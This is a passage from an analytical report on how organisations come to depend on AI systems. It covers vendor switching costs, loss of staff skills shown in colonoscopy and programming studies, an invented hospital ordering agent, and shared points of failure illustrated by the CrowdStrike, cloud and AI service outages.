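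The missing interfaces keep agencies from building a layer that works with every vendor, but they also limit lock-in by keeping agencies from integrating one vendor's model deeply into their own systems. Those connections are among the hardest things to move. Staff who only chat with a model build up prompts, habits and a history of conversations, which create a real switching cost, but probably a small one compared with that of the ordering agent.

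Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing service, defended the AI deals in MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI's ChatGPT*, arguing that agencies needed to try the technology before they could buy it sensibly. GSA also credits the deals with savings of about $1.4 billion, though that figure depends on what the agencies would otherwise have bought. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, acknowledged in August 2026 that the prices would "eventually increase," according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*.

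Two of the three prices have since gone up. From October 2026 until the end of 2028, agencies pay OpenAI half its standard price for what they use, with no minimum. Anthropic followed with a 40 percent discount, as FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* reports. Google has extended its 47-cent offer until the end of February 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

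These increases are weak evidence of lock-in, although they resemble the second year of the model. A vendor that sells below cost for a year has to raise its price afterwards even if its customers could leave for free. Stronger evidence would be a price above what the same vendor charges customers who have yet to choose. OpenAI's new terms do not fit that pattern, because they also give the same discount to state, local and tribal governments, many of which are presumably new to the product. Farrell and Klemperer would expect a compromise price in that case, because a vendor that must charge everyone the same price cannot exploit its old customers without putting off new ones.

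In October 2026, when its deal was about to end, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would give Anthropic a contract without competition so that it could keep using Claude. The department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarising. In FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, took this as an apparent admission of dependence and pointed out that the department had described fairly general chatbot services.

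The department then explained that the contract would last six months, while it arranged something longer. In FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*, the contracts lawyer David Timm noted that the department had managed without Claude earlier in the year, when a government-wide ban made it switch Claude off. It seems to have faced a moderate switching cost, high enough to make it skip a competition but too low to stop its work when it lost access.

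Older evidence suggests that such habits persist. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1993 study by Greenstein of how federal agencies bought mainframe computers in the 1970s. Greenstein found that agencies tended to return to their existing vendor, even after accounting for other reasons that vendor might suit them.

### How readily users change models

Many people seem to move easily between AI assistants. In a survey of chat assistant users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82 percent used at least two assistants and 53 percent at least three. Of the 45 people who used Claude, 14 had switched to it from another product. The survey probably shows switching costs near their lowest, because the sample leaned towards people comfortable with technology and someone who only uses a chat window has little to rebuild when they switch.

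Software developers have more to lose, and they also mix models. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied three months of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. Developers adopted new models within weeks, and each of the four popular apps he examined used several models at once.

Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a customer incurs once for each new supplier, from transaction costs, which recur with every switch. A developer who already runs two models has incurred the learning costs for both and can shift work between them at low cost. Keeping a second vendor in use therefore means incurring part of the switching cost early, before anyone can exploit it.

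Fradkin also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained more popular than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost more than twice as much and scored lower on a coding benchmark. Free movement between models does not explain this, though Google's limits on how much developers could use an early version of Gemini may account for part of it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, its users came mainly from the previous Claude model, and competitors had no obvious loss of users.

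This may not be lock-in, because a developer on OpenRouter can change models with very little work. The developers may have preferred Claude for reasons the benchmark missed, a possibility Fradkin leaves open. Studies of other markets have also had trouble separating switching costs from preference. Farrell and Klemperer mention an estimate that households behave as if changing breakfast cereals cost them $3.43, which was more than the price of any of the cereals. A household has nothing to rebuild when it changes cereals, so the estimate must include a good deal of habit and taste.

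More recent data show a large shift away from the leading American companies. Taboga estimated weekly traffic on OpenRouter in trillions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), counting the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI together:

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models of the four companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
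| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Taboga concludes that users' attachment to a vendor is not permanent. He also cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Lindy's move shows that even a company built on one model can switch when the savings are large enough.

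The falling share is harder to interpret. The four companies' traffic nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, while everyone else's grew more than fifteenfold. They lost share mostly because new work went elsewhere, which could happen even if none of their existing customers left. Farrell and Klemperer's theory predicts this, because a vendor with many locked-in customers has reason to keep its price high, so newcomers choose someone cheaper and the vendor's share shrinks. Distinguishing lock-in from free choice would require data on individual customers over time, which total traffic doesn't provide.

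OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because they chose a service designed to make changing models easy. A hospital that has connected one vendor's agent directly to its stock system would not appear in these data.

### Standard connections and AI that rewrites code

Standards reduce some of the work of switching models. The Model Context Protocol is a common format for connecting models to tools and data, so a hospital that has used it to connect a model to its stock system doesn't have to rebuild the connection for the next model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* accepts that the protocol lowers switching costs, but notes that products that use it still handle logins and the choice of model in their own ways. Companies can also install a gateway, which is software that passes each request to whichever model they prefer. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) expects gateways to lower switching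 costs over time, except where a company has built its product around one model's features.

A customer can benefit from these standards without switching vendors. A vendor that believes its customers could leave within a week has to treat them as if they might. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* likewise argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can hold down the prices of closed models even when few customers switch.

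AI itself may lower switching costs more than any standard. Coding agents can translate a program for another platform, write tests for the result and correct it until the tests pass, and this work makes up much of the cost of leaving any software. Klotz (2026) reports in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* that an index of software companies fell by about 25 percent in the first quarter of 2026, as investors came to expect firms to build the software they had been renting.

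Klotz thinks the expectation is overstated for most kinds of business software. Writing a program usually accounts for less than half of its lifetime cost, because someone has to run, repair and update it for years. Cheap coding therefore lowers the switching cost $S$, but a hospital that builds its own replacement also takes on the upkeep, which lowers the replacement's value $B$. Vendors use the same tools to fit their products more closely to how each customer works, which raises $S$ again. And a firm that writes its own software with an AI agent owns the code but may come to depend on the company that supplies the agent.

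The effect on the hospital depends on how much of its switching cost is code. Suppose that 20 of the 45 points in the later stage of the earlier example were for rewriting connections and tests, and that a coding agent reduces those 20 points to 5. The switching cost then falls to 30, the removal loss drops from 60 to 45, and the shortfall halves from 30 to 15. The operator's hold is much weaker, but most of the remaining 30 points are for work that a coding agent cannot finish alone, such as the security review, retraining staff and the months it takes the wards to trust a new system with their orders.

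## How people and organisations adapt their work to a system

Much of the difficulty of leaving a system comes from changes its users have made to their own staffing and routines. Vendors seldom have to demand these changes. Managers and staff make them because each one saves time or money as long as the system works. If the hospitals moved to a new ordering system, a coding agent could rewrite the connections to their software, but the hospitals would still be without the 24 buyers who left.

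### How the pharmacies come to rely on the agent

In the invented example, the hospitals start cautiously. One pharmacy manager lets the agent forecast demand for intravenous fluids, and a buyer checks each forecast against the old spreadsheet. If the agent fails, the buyer goes back to the spreadsheet the same morning. At this stage, the manager can see everything that the decision to use the agent puts at risk.

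After a few months of good forecasts, an analyst in the finance department starts using them to plan the hospitals' cash, and two suppliers ask for copies to schedule production. They decide this themselves, and although the pharmacy manager might hear about it, she has no reason to keep a list of everyone who uses the forecasts. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar among the companies that supply AI to one another. One system's output increasingly serves as another's input, often with little documentation of who depends on whom, and these networks have grown with little shared planning.

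By the second year, the operations director has moved the wards' ordering deadline from noon to six in the evening because the agent places orders within minutes. Even 30 buyers could not have met the new deadline by hand. Some buyers retire or resign, and the staffing director leaves their posts empty because orders still go out on time. Both directors assume that the agent will keep working, but neither has any reason to write that down.

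The old procedure falls out of use without anyone deciding to abandon it. The spreadsheet needs new products and prices every week, but the buyer who used to enter them now spends the week on orders the agent couldn't place. Within half a year, the spreadsheet has too many errors to use. The buyers who left also knew things that were never written in it, such as which supplier will deliver on a Sunday. Those who remain get out of practice with ordinary orders, and anyone who joins later never learns to place them by hand.

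The total stays hidden partly because each person sees only one team or one budget. But even someone who looked at both the staffing and the procedure could underestimate it by judging each change separately. Suppose the hospitals would need this many weeks to go back to ordering by hand:

| | Procedure up to date | Procedure out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 buyers | 0 | 2 |
| 6 buyers | 4 | 26 |

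Cutting the staff alone adds four weeks, and neglecting the procedure alone adds two. Adding the two assessments gives six weeks, but the changes together add 26. New staff can learn from a good manual, and experienced staff can manage without one, but new staff with no manual have to work everything out again. A plan reviewer who approved the agent on day one would have seen neither change, since both came later.

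Workers sometimes notice that they are becoming dependent on AI tools. In a survey of software practitioners, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found that 73.7 percent named over-dependence on AI tools as a challenge and 64.2 percent named declining skills. Only 44.5 percent said they mostly or completely trusted AI-written code that nobody had modified, so people may come to rely on a tool without trusting it much. One interviewee said that their first thought when facing a problem was now how to explain it better to the AI. The paper acknowledges that these are opinions, and they don't establish that anyone's ability has changed.

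### Losing one system and losing every system of its kind

The hospitals depend both on this particular agent and on AI of any kind, and they need a different fallback for each. If the agent's operator goes bankrupt, they can look for another vendor. Switching vendors won't help if a regulator suspends all AI ordering after a patient comes to harm, or if researchers find a flaw that every such agent shares.

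Let $B_v$ and $S_v$ be the value of another vendor's agent and the cost of switching to it, and let $B_h$ and $S_h$ be the same quantities for going back to human buyers. The position after removal is then

$$R_{\text{one}} = \max(B_v - S_v,\ B_h - S_h), \qquad R_{\text{all}} = B_h - S_h.$$

In the later stage of the earlier example, a hospital scored 130 with the agent, and the best substitute scored 115 with a switching cost of 45. Suppose that this substitute is a rival agent, and that human buyers would score 100 once a full team was working again, after a switching cost of 55. A hospital could prepare by keeping a second vendor's agent connected, which cuts $S_v$ to 5, or by keeping enough buyers in practice, which cuts $S_h$ to 10. Leaving aside what the preparations themselves cost, the hospital's position after removal would be:

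| Preparation | Only this agent goes | All such agents go |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 45 |
| Second vendor connected | 110 | 45 |
| Buyers kept in practice | 90 | 90 |

The second vendor is better protection than the buyers against losing this agent, but it wouldn't help if every agent were lost. The buyers would help in both cases, and they could share the job with simple non-AI software, such as a program that reorders a product whenever stock falls below ten days' supply.

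The two dependencies also give influence over the hospital in different ways. With a second vendor connected, the hospital would lose only 20 points by leaving its present vendor, so the present vendor cannot demand much. But the hospital would still lose 85 points if all such agents were suspended, so it would have as much reason as before to oppose a suspension. If most hospitals were in this position, a regulator could find it very hard to take the agents out of use for a month of safety tests, even though no single vendor had much power over anyone.

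Whether the hospital's staff can still do the work without AI largely determines how far it falls in the right-hand column. Researchers have begun to measure this ability by letting people use AI and then testing them without it.

### Endoscopists working without AI

The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

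*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. The study compared the three months before the introduction with the three months after it.

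| | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The removal loss can be split into benefit and shortfall if we assume that, had the doctors never adopted the software, their rate would have stayed where it was before the introduction. The loss is 2.9 points (25.3 minus 22.4), which combines a shortfall of 6.0 points with a benefit of −3.1 points. The benefit is negative because the doctors did slightly worse with AI than they had done without it a few months earlier, though this difference could be due to chance. A clinic that compared AI days with non-AI days in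 the same months would see a gain of 2.9 points and might conclude that the software had improved its work. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials of these tools overstate the benefit because the doctors in the unaided group may already have become worse at working alone.

All this assumes that AI caused the fall, which the study cannot establish. The date determined who got AI help in the second period, but the comparison between the two periods was not randomised. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study had no record of how long the doctors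 spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test Osmani's explanation.

The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier success had been partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of declining unaided skill only in this study and treats it as an early signal.

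Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) later ran a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

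| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced group while it was on. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, and most of the less experienced group's apparent gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after removal were 0.93 times the odds before AI, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, though the two studies counted different growths. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14.

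Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Budzyń and colleagues think AI may make doctors look around less, because an earlier experiment recorded fewer eye movements with AI on. If so, doctors might recover as soon as they have to search without it. The experienced Norwegians' colonoscopies in the last phase took place, on average, about four months after those with AI, so their average results could have hidden a dip lasting a few days or weeks. Such a dip would still matter a great deal to a hospital whose system had just failed. The experienced Norwegians may also have had little to recover from, since AI had not improved their results.

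A third study fits the idea of a temporary effect less well. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years and, like the Polish doctors, kept using AI in some procedures while working unaided in others. Yet doctors with high detection rates at the start continued to improve in their unaided work, and those with low rates showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues caution that ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a loss.

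These doctors all kept performing colonoscopies themselves, and the software only marked spots on their screens. The ordering agent handles routine orders from start to finish, so the six remaining buyers get no practice at them. They could well lose more skill than the doctors did and take longer to recover it. The other 24 buyers have left, and even if they could recover their skills quickly, the hospitals would first have to persuade them to come back.

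### Learning a job with AI at hand

New buyers have no old skill to lose, but people who start a job with AI may never learn to do it alone.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several tasks at once. Judy Hanwen Shen was in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, and Alex Tamkin worked at Anthropic. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, with instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

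The AI group scored on average 4.15 points lower out of 27 and was not significantly faster. The difference in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those using it. Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors taught the group without AI how the library worked.

Results within the AI group varied widely. Four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Two others who also had it write the code, but then questioned it until they understood the result, averaged 86 percent. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent and finished almost as fast as those who delegated everything. These groups are tiny. The participants also chose how they worked, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

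Shen and Tamkin's trial shows that finishing a task with AI can leave people knowing less about the work than finishing it without AI. The trial lasted about an hour and tested knowledge with a quiz, so it cannot show how the programmers would have coped without AI after a year on the job. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect from agents that do the whole job, because people using the trial's chat assistant still had to write their own questions.

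Another experiment found better work and poorer memory of it in the same people. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students completed a coding task with AI and 26 without.

| Average score, from 0 to 1 | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Recall after 48 hours | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The students with AI recalled less immediately after the task, and the gap hardly grew over two days, so they had apparently taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten more. Just after submitting their code, 41 percent of them could not recall any line of it. An employer judging only the finished work would have preferred this group.

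The price of help also seems to affect how often people use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles alone, then with AI on request, then alone again. Participants asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. The second finding is weaker evidence of the help's effect, because people who ask for help may differ from those who don't.

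### When people keep or gain skill

AI help does not always weaken people's unaided skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several experiments that tested people after taking AI away. In one, by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse on their own afterwards than students who had never had it. A version that guided students through the problems largely prevented this harm. In another experiment, Karny and colleagues detected neither a loss nor a gain in unaided skill. The design of the tool seems to matter, so it would be useful for a plan reviewer to ask whether a system explains its work or only delivers it.

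Longer-term evidence comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website that does not enforce restrictions on AI, from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Among users with no link to the two major international student contests, those with stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. But among newer competitors who had reached the contest for university students, where the rules forbid AI, those whose practice had shifted further towards AI tended to do better there.

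The study's explanation is that some people use AI to practise more effectively while others use it instead of practising, and that qualifying for a contest without AI selects for the first group. Nobody assigned these users to practise one way or the other, so AI may not have caused either pattern.

Evidence on whole careers or workplaces is harder to find. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of how people use AI contain millions of observations but nothing about what users learned, while experiments that test learning have at most about a thousand participants. The pharmacies would have the same difficulty, because the agent's logs would record every order a buyer approved, but the orders might look equally good whether or not the buyer could have placed them alone.

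## How one system becomes a single point of failure

If a hospital's ordering agent becomes unavailable and its own buyers are out of practice, it can borrow buyers from a neighbour, unless the neighbour adopted the same agent and no longer has practised buyers either. The harm to each user therefore depends partly on what other users have chosen. A reviewer who assesses one hospital at a time will miss this, even if every assessment is correct.

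### Ten reasonable choices

Suppose that ten organisations each run their own ordering system and that each system is down 1 percent of the time. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so that one system's failure makes another's no more likely. The probability that all ten are down at a given moment is

$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}.$$

Suppose ten services each rely on a different system, and each system is down 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. Over the whole age of the universe, all ten would be down at once for a total of a few thousandths of a second. If they all rely on one system that is also down 1 percent of the time, all ten would be down at once for about 88 hours a year.

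| | Ten separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Time a given organisation is down | 1% | 1% |
| Average number down at once | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Time at least one is down | 9.6% | 1% |
| Time all ten are down | $10^{-20}$ | 1% |

An organisation that looks only at its own downtime has no reason to prefer either column. It may still prefer the shared system, because a large vendor can afford better engineers. If the shared system is down only 0.2 percent of the time, joining it cuts each organisation's downtime by four fifths. Yet even if no organisation makes a mistake, the probability that all ten fail together rises from $10^{-20}$ to 0.002.

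An outage at all ten hospitals at once does more harm than the same total downtime spread out, because hospitals normally take each other's patients and lend each other medicines, and they can't do this when all of them are in trouble.

The 1 percent figure is probably too high for a complete outage of a leading AI service. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?* counted 17 incidents at Anthropic's Claude over the 12 months to August 2026, lasting just under 14 hours in total, or 0.16 percent of the time. The count is based on users' complaints, so it presumably misses faults that affected few people.

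Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Let $p$ be the share of time each system is down for reasons of its own, and let $q$ be the share of time that a supplier they all use is down. Then $n$ systems are all down with probability

$$q + (1-q)\,p^n.$$

With ten systems, $p$ at 1 percent and $q$ at 0.1 percent, the probability that all ten fail together is almost exactly 0.1 percent. That is $10^{17}$ times the probability from the first calculation, even if the organisations bought from ten different vendors.

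### Fallback plans that count on the same spare capacity

Suppose ten organisations rely on the same AI system, and each plans to move to a rival service if it fails. The rival has spare capacity for two of them. Any one organisation can test its plan and find that it works, but if the shared system fails and all ten turn to the rival on the same morning, eight of them will be left without service.

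The same spare capacity would have been ample if the ten organisations had used separate systems that failed independently, because more than two would have needed the rival at once for only about an hour a year. With a shared system, the rival is short of capacity for all 88 hours of downtime. An unchanged fallback plan can therefore stop working because other organisations adopt the same system.

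The removal loss is larger when many hospitals lose the same agent at once. In the earlier example, a hospital that lost its agent fell from 130 to 70 if it moved to a rival agent and to 45 if it went back to ordering by hand. If ten such hospitals lose the agent together, two move to the rival and eight go back to ordering by hand, for an average of 50. Even 45 is optimistic, because all eight would be trying to hire from the same small pool of experienced buyers.

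Switching to a fallback too hastily can also cause damage. The cloud company Amazon Web Services described one case in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. During its October 2025 outage, software that spreads requests across servers repeatedly marked healthy servers as faulty, and an automatic failover took them out of service. Customers got errors wherever the remaining servers could not carry the load. Engineers restored service by turning off the automatic failover.

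There is less evidence about spare capacity among AI services. International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* (2026) reports that users turned to Claude, Gemini and Copilot when ChatGPT had problems on 3 June 2026, but it doesn't give figures for how many switched. It reports that the disruption affected hundreds of users, so it would not have tested whether the rivals could serve all of ChatGPT's users.

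### Finding the weak point in a dependency graph

A dependency graph has a node for each organisation or system and a link wherever one relies on another. A cut vertex is a node whose removal splits the network into disconnected parts. For example, suppose a hospital can order through agent A or agent B, and both run on the same cloud service, which passes the orders to the suppliers. The cloud service is a cut vertex because removing it disconnects the hospital from the suppliers.

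| Node removed | Route left from hospital to suppliers |
|---|---|
| Agent A | Through agent B and the cloud |
| Agent B | Through agent A and the cloud |
| Cloud service | None |

The cloud service is the only cut vertex, and the hospital may have no contract with it. Once somebody has drawn the network, a computer can find every cut vertex quickly, even among thousands of nodes.

The method treats all links as alternatives, but some are requirements. If the hospital's staff need a separate login service to use either agent, nobody can order without that service. Yet it is not a cut vertex, because it sits at the edge of the network and removing it disconnects nothing else. The method also leaves out capacity, so a link to a rival counts the same whether the rival could serve two hospitals or ten.

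Mapping the network is harder than analysing it, because a buyer knows its own suppliers but seldom knows who supplies them. Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that models that seem like separate choices may depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform. A supplier can also switch cloud providers without telling its customers, which leaves their map of the network out of date.

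People tend to discover shared dependencies when something breaks. When the network company Cloudflare had an outage in November 2025, it disrupted ChatGPT and reportedly Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). A firm that paid for both so that each could back up the other may have lost access to both at once.

A failure can also disable the tools people use to respond to it. Cloudflare (2025) reported that most customers could not log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had failed. *Cloudflare outage affects global internet services* (w.media, 2025) reported that Downdetector, a site where people check whether a service is down, also became briefly inaccessible. In the AWS outage, the customer support centre switched to another region as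 planned, but a subsystem that held account data then locked legitimate users out.

Improvised fixes create dependencies that nobody has documented. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for firms to ask after the Cloudflare outage, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether anyone planned to undo those changes.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The best-known recent failure of this kind involved CrowdStrike's security software, which runs on customers' own computers, rather than a cloud or an AI model that people talk to. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company sent a routine update to the Windows version at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024.

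According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), its software expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21, which made the software read outside the memory it was allowed to use and crashed the computer. More than 8 million machines restarted repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Customers got many of them running again within hours, but it took until 29 July for about 99 percent of the installed copies to be back online.

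A supplier with a modest share of its market can still serve nearly every company in one industry. CrowdStrike had an estimated 15 percent of its market in 2023, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024), yet its outage hit a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, including every airline on the list. A reviewer therefore has to count users within the group whose members would need each other's help in an outage.

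The usual loss figure comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). According to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, it covers only direct losses (lost revenue and extra expenses) to Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. It excludes smaller firms, foreign firms and stranded passengers. Six airlines lost about $860 million, an average of $143 million each, while manufacturers, the largest sector by revenue, lost $36 million in total. Parametrix modelled these losses from its own monitoring data rather than the companies' accounts. It also sells insurance against outages, so it has an interest in people taking such losses seriously.

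### The cloud outages of late 2025

Three infrastructure companies had outages within a month of one another. The AWS outage began on 19 October in the company's northern Virginia region, when the address of an important database disappeared from the directory that other software uses to find it. AWS ran three copies of the program that updates these addresses, so that updates would continue if one failed. One copy fell behind and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old set as outdated, which left no address at all.

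Ten days later, Microsoft made a mistaken configuration change to Azure Front Door, which delivers web content for Microsoft and its customers. Parametrix's *Azure AFD Outage* (2025) reports that the disruption lasted from 15:45 to 00:05 UTC. On 18 November, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare doubled the size of a file that its software reads to recognise automated visitors. The file exceeded a built-in limit, and the software crashed.

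| Outage | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, 19–20 October | About 14½ hours, with the database itself back after 3 | Nearly 70,000 organisations |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October | 8 hours 20 minutes | Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customer websites |
| Cloudflare, 18 November | About 5½ hours, with most traffic back after 3 | A network that serves about 20% of the world's websites |

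The AWS figure is an estimate by CyberCube, a firm that analyses risk for insurers. InfoQ (2025) described the reach of the Azure failure. The AWS outage also affected customers outside Virginia. Some could not sign in to their accounts in other regions because the sign-in service relied on the Virginia region, so paying for servers elsewhere did not fully protect them.

Estimates of the AWS losses differ because they count different things. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimated that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million. CyberCube estimated losses of $38 million to $581 million worldwide, but counted only those that insurers would cover, and Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) reported that the likely figure was about $40 million. Most cyber policies pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours of an outage, according to Parametrix. Both estimates appeared within days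 of the outage, before companies could have reported results.

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had a defensible reason for sending changes everywhere at once. Both sell protection against attackers who constantly change their methods, and Cloudflare refreshes the file involved every few minutes. A slow rollout would have caught the faults but left customers exposed for longer. After its failure, CrowdStrike began releasing updates to one group of customers after another and gave customers more control over the timing.

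### AI services in 2026

Interruptions of AI services were frequent in 2026 and mostly short. The companies often gave no cause, or only a few words about it.

| Date | Services affected | Duration | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | ChatGPT | Under an hour | None |
| 25 July | ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API | About 3 hours | None |
| 24 August | Claude's chat, coding tool and API | Not reported | Identified but not disclosed |
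| 3 September | ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | From about half an hour to 3½ hours | A different one from each company |
| 29 September | All Claude products | At least 45 minutes | None |

Complaints on Downdetector peaked at just over 15,000 on 4 February, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT was down* (2026). International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?* reported that the July outage was OpenAI's fourth disruption in four days. The outage stopped the chatbot, the coding assistant Codex and the API at once. Outlook Business' *Claude Down! Users Report Outage Across Chat, Code And API* quoted a user who expected people with overnight automated tasks to find the work undone in the morning.

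Schoon (2026), in *It's not just you, Claude is down in confirmed partial outage*, reported Claude's outage on 29 September. Anthropic restored most existing chats first, but a second fault kept people from signing in. Digital Trends' *Anthropic's Claude is having a major breakdown today* reported that the company advised anyone still logged in not to sign out.

The reported length of an outage can overstate the disruption. IsAIDownNow's *OpenAI Codex problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) lists an incident of nearly 26 hours, but that figure combines two separate faults. The first disrupted conversations for about four hours, and the second affected only Codex's work on the code-hosting site GitHub. The tracker never recorded anything worse than problems for some users. Complaint counts can also mislead, because they measure how many people went to a website to complain rather than how much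 work stopped.

The outage of 3 September is the most relevant to joint failure, because three rivals went down on the same morning. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called this unusual. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", which shows that the centre served other firms. Public information does not confirm that the three failures had a common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* left open whether they were a coincidence or the result of an unseen shared dependency.

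The timing alone cannot settle whether the outages had a shared cause, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each of three services has $m$ incidents a year at random times, each lasting a fraction $d$ of a year. All three will overlap about $3m^3d^2$ times a year. With 17 incidents of 49 minutes, as Outage.Report counted for Claude, they would overlap about once in 8,000 years, so a shared cause looks likely. With 100 incidents of two hours, which is conceivable if one counts every partial fault, they would overlap about once in six years. Faults also cluster in working hours, when traffic is high and engineers are making changes, so real coincidences are more common than the formula implies. One failure could also cause another without any shared supplier, if users who had lost ChatGPT all tried Claude.

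Having several suppliers gave limited protection that morning. The coding tool Cursor, which uses models from more than one company, blamed its own disruption on simultaneous trouble at Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

### What control of a hub allows

In all these cases the hub failed by accident. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is about the deliberate use of hubs. (The Farrell who wrote with Klemperer is the economist Joseph Farrell.) It argues that traffic in international networks for money and information concentrates on a few hubs, so these networks have not spread power as evenly as many people expected. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with institutions able to use that authority, can deny others access to the hub (the "chokepoint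 effect") and observe what passes through it (the "panopticon effect").

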